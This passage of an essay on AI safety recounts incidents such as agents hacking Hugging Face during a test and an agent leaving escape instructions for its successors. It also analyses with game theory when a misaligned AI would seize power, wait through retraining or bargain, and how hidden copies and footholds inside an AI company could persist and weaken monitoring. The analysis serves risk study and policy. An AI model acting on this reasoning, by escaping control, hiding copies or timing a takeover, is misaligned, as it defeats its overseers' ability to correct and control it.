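AI companies reacted fastest. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. But on 1 September, six weeks after admitting its part in the attack, it said it would soon release Astra, the first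 model it had rated as critical for hacking ability. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies quickly locked systems down while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind.

In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website, a White House task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Three federal agencies then published guidance that covers near-misses and any significant uninstructed action that gets around an operator's controls, even if it harms no outsider. Townsend (2026) notes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the ten recommended practices are voluntary.

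Congress did less. On 23 July, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill was drafted before news of the attack broke, and that it would require developers to report only certain serious events outside structured testing. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. In September the Senate had three AI proposals and no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

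Existing laws fit the incidents poorly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that none of them has clearly met the definition in California's reporting law, or the similar definitions in the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Office opened an investigation after it judged OpenAI's report insufficient, but lawyers can argue that the AI Act did not require a report.

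A failure also can't serve as a warning to people who never hear about it. OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia that an agent had breached a government health statistics site, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked. As Hoefer notes, a report that helps others prevent the next incident could also help someone sue the company.

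### How people might explain a failure away

People who agree on the facts of an incident can still draw opposite lessons. Klonick found three readings of the Hugging Face attack within about a week. Enthusiasts admired the models' skill, people worried about extinction called for a ban on superintelligence, and many security experts blamed OpenAI for a badly built test. Klonick favours the last reading and thinks OpenAI's awed description of its own models also served as advertising. She wants audits, compulsory incident reports and liability for harm to outsiders, all of which would also help against a misaligned AI.

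The evidence partly supports Klonick. OpenAI found that its usual safeguards could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems in this kind of test. But the agents also found previously unknown flaws and regained internet access after staff had rebuilt the service. Officials who attribute all of this to weak security might expect stronger security to solve the problem.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out conditions that an incident must meet to change policy. It must happen early enough, be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People must blame AI and turn against further AI development instead of becoming keener on it. Someone must also have a suitable policy ready. The Hugging Face attack was sudden and clearly the work of AI, but it disrupted few people's lives. Even the victim did not turn against AI, since Hugging Face's chief executive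 publicly thanked OpenAI's team and called the agents' autonomy "quite mind-blowing".

Some warnings lead people to build or use more of what alarmed them. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which frightened Americans into spending heavily on a space race. After attackers used Claude for most of a hacking operation in 2025, Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. The argument is reasonable, but it turns a warning about AI into a reason to use more of it.

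*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a warning by itself would do little to slow a race between rivals. Suppose a disaster would do a country 100 units of harm whoever caused it, and its own project and its rival's each carry a 10% risk. The country's expected loss is 10 units whether it goes first or lets its rival do so. If a warning convinces it that the harm would be 200 units, both expected losses rise to 20 and its choice stays the same. If it thinks its rival's project carries a 20% risk while its own carries 10%, the warning makes going first look better, because the expected loss it avoids by doing so rises from 10 units to 20. This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. A severe enough warning could still slow the race if it led regulators to change the rewards, for instance by making developers liable for disasters.

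Signs of trouble before 2026 had less effect. *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and development has sped up. The muted reaction was partly reasonable, because researchers had designed many of those tests to provoke bad behaviour. The reaction to xAI's chatbot Grok is harder to excuse. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and within a week the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

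### What later systems might learn

AI systems can also learn from failures. In August 2026, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about earlier red flags. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that in one case, an agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's infrastructure. Developers also train new models on public text, which includes detailed reports of past failures. Keeping those reports secret would prevent other companies and governments from learning from them.

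Developers have an advantage here because they decide what the next model learns. They can fix a known weakness everywhere at once and test the new model thousands of times in situations like the one that went wrong. But if training punishes only the attempts that people detect, a model might learn to hide its attempts instead of giving them up. A single test cannot distinguish between these outcomes, so Astra's perfect score is only moderately reassuring.

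### Whether weaker systems would try first

People would have the best chance to learn if the first attempts came from systems too weak to succeed. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that this might happen because waiting is also risky for an AI. Bayesian Investor's *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* (2023) adds that competition from other AIs could push an AI to act early, and that it might misjudge its chances because it would have had no practice predicting how people would react. Bayesian Investor's gut feeling was that a scenario like this was more than 10% likely.

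Mistaken attempts are more likely because systems that overestimate their chances are more likely to act. For example, 100 AI systems might each have a true 5% chance of success but act only if they believe the chance is above 50%. If 99 judge their chances roughly correctly and one is wildly optimistic, only the optimist acts. People would take warning from its failure but learn little about how a patient and accurate system would behave.

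*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* argues that such failures are unlikely, because very few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed, and those few would probably recognise their weakness and wait. It sets a high standard for a warning shot, which would have to change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that this range is wider than the post supposes. The agents at OpenAI did serious damage without coming close to taking power, and they did not wait, perhaps because they were pursuing a test score and had no long-term plan. But the incidents probably did not meet the post's standard, and no survey has shown that most sceptics changed their minds.

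Warnings could become rarer as systems improve. Carlsmith points out that a more capable system would better understand the consequences of getting caught, so it might misbehave less often even if its aims were no better. Fewer incidents could then mean either that training had worked or that the systems had become more careful. People would need other evidence to tell which, such as unannounced tests or a better understanding of how a model reaches its decisions. They would have less time to find it if AI were already speeding up its own development, so *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) puts the best time to intervene before that acceleration starts.

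### Gains that last without growing

An attempt can also stall halfway and leave an AI with gains that people do not take back. For example, the AI might secretly direct a profitable company, which could survive for years if it paid its bills and gave nobody a reason to investigate. But to grow much larger, the company would need loans, licences and many new employees, all of which would bring closer scrutiny.

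An AI's gains can level off at a fixed size. Suppose an AI adds 100 hidden copies of itself each month, while people find and delete 10% of all its copies. With 200 copies, it loses only 20 a month, so the number grows. At 1,000 copies, it loses as many as it adds, and growth stops. If people doubled the deletion rate to 20%, the number would settle at 500 rather than fall to zero.

The computer worm Conficker lasted in a similar way. Starting in 2008, it spread to millions of machines before security companies and internet registries blocked most of the addresses its makers could use to send it orders. About 400,000 machines still carried it in 2015 because their owners had never cleaned them. An advanced AI needs far more computing power than a worm, so its copies would be harder to hide on neglected office computers.

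An AI could keep territory that is too dangerous for others to attack. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* describes an AI that tries to take over the world but gains only North Korea before people stop it. Other governments might leave it there, since an invasion would risk nuclear war. The Kim family has ruled the country since 1948 without conquering the South. An AI that replaced them would have soldiers and workers who were used to obeying, but it would have no advanced chip factories and would rely on China for much of its fuel.

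Supporters can outlast their leader. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Japan later executed the cult's founder and 12 others. Its successor groups still had more than 1,500 members in the early 2020s. Unlike a cult's followers, an AI's followers could restart their leader from a saved copy if they had kept one and could pay for the computers.

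A foothold inside an AI company would be more dangerous than any of these, because the company would keep supplying it with computing power and better models. Cotra wrote in late August 2026 that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting group inside an AI company within six months. They might then recruit each new model and weaken the monitoring meant to find them, while the company handed over more of its work. Cotra said that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. This is a personal impression, and it relies on her expectation that AI will keep improving extremely fast. But a hidden group that stayed small could gain power this way just by surviving until the company had built stronger models.

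## Seize power, wait or bargain: which an AI would choose

An AI that had some chance of taking power would still have to decide whether to try. It might get more of what it wants by working within the law, waiting until it was stronger, or making a deal with people. People can influence this choice because they control much of what the AI can expect if it doesn't try to seize power.

### When an attempt would be rational

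In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sets out what has to be true before an AI would rationally try to take over. The AI has to make plans, carry them out consistently, and include a takeover among the plans it considers. It has to care about results in the world over a period long enough to win power and then use it. It also has to prefer its best takeover plan to its benign alternative, which is the best outcome it can expect if it does not try to take over.

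Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of the earlier conditions, since a useful assistant has to plan and get results. He is less sure that these AIs will have long time horizons. He also thinks writers on AI risk have neglected the comparison between seizing power and the benign alternative.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but even if she does, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

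A simple formula captures most of this. Let S be the value of success to the AI, F the value of failure, B the value of the benign alternative, and p the chance of success. On average, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F. This is more than B only if

p > (B − F) / (S − F)

| Situation | S | B | F | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does fairly well without a takeover | 100 | 60 | 0 | Over 60% |
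| It does very well without one | 100 | 90 | 0 | Over 90% |
| Failure costs it little | 100 | 60 | 50 | Over 20% |
| It expects deletion whatever it does | 100 | 0 | 0 | Any chance at all |

The last row shows why threats alone may not work. If an AI expects people to delete it anyway, they have nothing to threaten it with. The third row suggests that leniency towards failed rebels is dangerous, but that depends on how well people treat AIs that don't rebel. Suppose developers promised to store every retired model and perhaps run it again later, whether or not it had behaved. If this raised both B and F by 20 points from the first row, to 80 and 20, the AI would need a 75% chance of success to make rebelling worthwhile, instead of 60%.

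Carlsmith uses "inhibitions" to mean an AI's aversion to what it would have to do to take power. Suppose an AI without inhibitions would need a 60% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. If it disliked the necessary lying and violence enough to take 20 points off the value of an attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, it would need an 80% chance. If the dislike took off 40 points or more, even certain success would not be worth it. An AI might also value power less if it had to destroy much of the world to get it. If a war would reduce the value of success from 100 to 75, the same AI would need an 80% chance even without inhibitions.

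### The assumption that takeover is easy

Carlsmith argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic case for AI risk makes these calculations unnecessary because it assumes that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that its inhibitions do not rule out. For example, an AI trained never to lie might find a way to mislead people that it does not classify as lying. Under these assumptions, even a slight preference for power would be enough to make the AI try to take over.

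Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip shows how much this assumes. The AI takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith replies that the plan looks much worse if it carries even a 1% risk that people will shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, and ruling the world would make it completely sure. With B at 99.9, S at 100 and F at 0, it would need more than a 99.9% chance of taking over, so a 99% chance would not be enough.

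Carlsmith finds the classic scenario disturbingly plausible, in which the first superintelligence could have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast. But he points out that it would arrive in a world where slightly weaker AIs were already working, some of them on security. He is more pessimistic about avoiding a broader kind of vulnerability, in which people stay in charge only because their AIs choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrain them succeed. In that situation, several AIs that nobody could trust might be guarding one another.

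One reader of the 2024 essay doubts that the benign alternative would restrain a misaligned AI at all. The reader thinks this alternative would be worth almost nothing to the AI, because the AI would probably share almost no values with people and people probably couldn't commit to sharing the future with it. The reader also expects that an AI steered towards harmless plans would choose ones that only looked harmless while improving its position.

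Much of this disagreement depends on how much an AI values more resources once it has some. Suppose ruling everything is worth 100 to an AI, a failed takeover is worth nothing (F = 0), and people credibly offer it 1% of the world's resources. If it values every additional unit equally, the offer is worth 1, and it would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 1%. If a modest amount gives it most of what it wants, it might value the same offer at 90 and need a chance above 90%. Nobody can yet tell reliably which kind of AI a given training method will produce, which is a strong reason to avoid training AIs to pursue unlimited amounts of anything.

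### Acting now or later

Bostrom used "treacherous turn" to describe an AI cooperating while it is weak, then pursuing its own aims once nobody can stop it. *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons for the change. A weak AI gains more from trade than from force, and it needs to look friendly so that its operators do not switch it off or change its goals. A strong enough AI could take what it wants and resist its operators. Good behaviour by a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of what it would do once it is strong.

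Waiting is risky if the AI might not survive until it is ready. For example, its chance of success might be 10% today and rise by ten percentage points a month, but each month its developer might also retrain it to have other aims.

| Months waited | Chance if its aims survive | Overall chance with a 30% monthly risk | Overall chance with a 60% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
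| 1 | 20% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 14.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 40% | 13.7% | 2.6% |

With a 30% monthly risk, the AI does best to wait two months. With a 60% risk, it does best to act at once, even though it will probably fail. In both cases, it should act only if it values the benign alternative less than the gamble. An AI that expects to lose its aims soon may see little value in behaving well, so frequent retraining could provoke early attempts. Frequent retraining would also leave less time to prepare, and most of those attempts would come from weaker systems. An AI that expected its successor to share its aims would have much less reason to hurry, as with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which designs its own successor.

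Sotala applies similar reasoning to rival AIs. Suppose two systems could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers have misaligned systems that are not yet very capable. Each system suspects that another is ahead, so it turns on people despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

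Sotala adds that an AI might first move against its makers only to gain enough independence to defend itself against a more powerful AI's takeover, rather than to rule. Such a system could be open to an offer of protection from people if it believed they could stop its rival. Without such an offer, developers might mistake its attempt to protect itself for the start of a conquest, and the AI might expect them to make that mistake.

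### What the theory of war predicts

Two sides can want incompatible things without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war, given that war destroys things both sides could have shared. If they agree about who would probably win, both should always prefer some settlement to war.

For example, suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. War is therefore worth 30 − 10 = 20 to the AI and 70 − 10 = 60 to humanity. Any settlement that gives the AI between 20 and 40 is better for both than war, because it leaves humanity with between 60 and 80.

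In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AIs with roughly human abilities. He concludes that the usual reasons for peace might fail even if both sides acted rationally.

Bargaining could fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI thought it had a 60% chance while people still put it at 30%, the AI would demand at least 50 and people would offer at most 40. Since war would lose the two sides a combined 20 points, no deal is possible when the AI's estimate exceeds people's by more than that. Goldstein expects large disagreements because test scores do not translate into chances of military victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and people might assume that a machine could never really resist them. Each side would also have reason to bluff.

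People could narrow this gap by measuring AI abilities better and running war games, as Goldstein recommends. But an AI might not want to help. If its best chance depended on a flaw it had found in a computer network, it could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which people would then fix. It might also fear that proof of its strength would persuade people to shut it down.

Even if both sides agree about the odds, a deal they both prefer to war can fail because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. This is called a commitment problem. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 30% today to 80% next year, and that only the division of resources next year matters. Today, both sides would prefer a permanent deal giving the AI 35 to a war. But next year the AI could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it would demand at least that much, whatever it had promised.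 People would then keep at most 30, but they can expect 60 from fighting now, so they attack. The AI can foresee this and might attack first.

In this example, people prefer war now if they expect the AI's chance to rise above 50%, again a change of more than 20 percentage points. Slower growth would leave room for a series of smaller deals. Goldstein notes that the shift could be fast because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs increasingly help to improve other AIs. He therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting AIs' ability to improve themselves or one another.

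Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to let people fit an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and it would be stronger if people let it improve itself a little. Countries have the same trouble dividing strategic high ground, because whoever holds it has an advantage in the next war.

History supports this theory in some cases but not others, so applying it mechanically is risky. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when a much larger shift in power was coming. Moral reluctance might likewise keep people from striking first at an AI.

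Goldstein also worries that a war with AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or avoided poison gas because each side expected the other to do the same. AIs might have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, perhaps by giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. That could give both sides a border to respect, but it could also give a misaligned AI the protected base it would need for a takeover.

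### Would rights make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as corporations can. They are thinking of AIs that are misaligned, reason strategically and are strong enough to have some chance against people without being sure of winning. Their argument starts from a table of what each side gains:

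| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by people could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Each side gains more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each get 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Salib and Goldstein think current law encourages people to attack. AI systems are property, and a company loses money on a system that spends its time on its own aims. The company benefits from shutting the system down, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

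Salib and Goldstein show that giving AIs a right not to be shut down is enough only with some payoffs. Suppose the AI obeys while people exploit it, and the two share the 5,000 that people would have gained by attacking. The AI has to get more than 1,000, or it would rather fight. People have to keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone. A split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people meets both conditions, but if the total were 3,999, no split could. People would also have to give something up every day to honor the right, so an AI would have reason to expect them to withdraw it.

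An AI and humanity could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it and perhaps nobody would be left to bring a case. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor ordinary trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would gain from making another.

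In their illustration, each trade is worth 3 to each side. If those gains are added to the 3,000 from peace, 667 trades make peace worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade does not remove the danger in this simple version. But more trade means that each side needs to be more confident the other will attack before attacking is the better choice. With 1,000 expected trades, each side should attack only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. With 2,000, the threshold is 80%.

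These sums count every future trade in full, but an AI might value later trades less. If it expects to lose its aims next month, trades ten years away are worth little to it. If it expects to be able to seize everything in five years, it may trade peacefully only until then. Salib and Goldstein reply that peaceful trade could stay profitable for longer than many people expect. Even an AI that did every job better than people might leave some work to them, because its own time would be more valuable on other work.

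That argument shows that people could still find something to sell, but not that they could live on the proceeds. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, although horses could still pull a plough. Unlike horses, people own land, power stations and computers, so they could live partly on rent. Their safety would then depend on whether an AI kept respecting their property after it no longer needed their work.

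Goldstein's own theory of war suggests another objection. If AIs could keep what they earned, they could buy more computers and grow stronger, and people who expected this would have more reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs might use contracts to gain power, but judge that the rights would on balance reduce the danger wherever they changed behaviour at all. They also argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence. Property could both strengthen AIs and deter them. Limiting how much computing power an AI could own might keep most of the benefit while slowing the shift in power, though an AI might use human partners to hide what it owned.

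Companies would probably resist the proposal, since few would spend billions of dollars on a system that could keep its earnings. *Making deals with early schemers* considers the smaller step of offering deals to early AIs that secretly have other aims. Suppose such an AI expects its developer to replace it and has a 5% chance of taking over. If success is worth 100 to it and failure nothing, an attempt is worth 5, so it would do better to confess in return for a payment it valued at 10. For the deal to work, the AI would have to believe that people would pay, perhaps long after they had replaced it, and people would have to check that it had told them everything. If a company broke its promise, later AIs would be less willing to accept a deal.

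### Barnett's case for expecting trade

Matthew Barnett thinks most people who worry about AI takeover overlook how well an AI could do lawfully. In a reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he imagines an AI that wins the right to own its labour, sells its services and buys an enormous number of paperclips. If it tried to take over violently, it would suffer losses in war, risk discovery and face severe punishment if it lost. Other AIs would also fight back if its victory would hurt their aims, even if they didn't care about people.

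Barnett distinguishes between whether an AI could take over and whether it would gain by doing so. As AIs became richer and stronger, a takeover might become easier, but they would also have more to lose and might get most of what they wanted by compromise. B in the formula could therefore rise along with p. For example, an AI might value success at 100 and failure at 0. If its chance of success rose from 30% to 80% while the value of its benign alternative rose from 60 to 90, it would still do better not to try.

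Barnett adds that almost nobody else fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. This is good evidence that different values do not always lead to war, but much weaker evidence about beings of very unequal power, because he lives under a state that protects him and among people with broadly similar abilities. The East India Company mostly traded for about 150 years, then took over Bengal once it had the opportunity. Trade has not always prevented war between equals either. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

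Another reader objected that an AI could harm people without breaking the law. In the reader's example, AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then fill the ocean floor with factories until the seas boil. The reader was willing to replace the bribes with lawful lobbying. Barnett considered the original scheme violent and unlawful, but conceded that his argument did not address people gradually and peacefully handing control to AIs. Peaceful trade could therefore make a sudden seizure less likely without preventing people from losing influence more slowly.

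A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* finds it plausible that AIs would try to take control if they acted as one agent, were powerful enough and did not care about people at all. If they were divided or partly shared people's values, the commenter thinks the outcome would be hard to predict. A reply gives a view common among social scientists, that war usually brings greater losses and risks than trade if the parties are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. Goldstein's work mainly shows how an AI and humanity could fail to meet those conditions. Barnett's case is therefore strongest for AIs of moderate power whose abilities people can measure and whose strength changes slowly.

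### Why AIs would side with each other

Many takeover scenarios require several AIs to cooperate. Carlsmith says they might do so because they share long-term aims, as copies of one model probably would, or because they have different aims but make a deal that each expects to benefit from. Even copies might not share aims if each wanted power for itself, just as clones of a selfish person would compete.

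AIs with different aims would have no clear reason to make deals only with one another. The Tlaxcalans, for example, sided with the Spanish against the Aztecs, their fellow Mesoamericans. Barnett expects any future war of conquest to be fought between coalitions that each include people and AIs, rather than between all AIs and all people.

People would have some advantages as partners, including courts, contracts and a reputation to protect. An AI that proposes a secret rebellion is asking its allies to trust a partner already deceiving everyone else, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. A human government could also reward an informer immediately. Suppose five AIs with different aims plan a takeover that has a 50% chance of success, after which they would share the prize equally. If the whole prize is worth 100 to each AI and failure is worth nothing, each has an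 expected payoff of 10. A government could win over one of the AIs by offering it something it valued at more than 10, and a single informer might expose the rest. If each AI had an independent 20% chance of informing, the chance that at least one did would be 67%.

Other considerations favour an alliance of AIs. People might refuse to bargain with a misaligned AI, or offer it too little. An AI that wanted as much as possible might prefer half of everything to a small, safe share. AIs might find ways to check each other's intentions that people could not use or did not know about. They might also arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover, so that none had to rely on promises. AIs that failed to cooperate at first might succeed once developers had made them more capable.

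An informer would also have to be believed. Investigators could fairly easily confirm evidence that an AI had tried to copy itself to an outside server. They would find it much harder to judge a claim that another company's AI had hidden a subtle flaw in the design of its successor, especially if that AI accused the informer of the same thing. People would then have to decide which AI to trust on a question they could not answer themselves.
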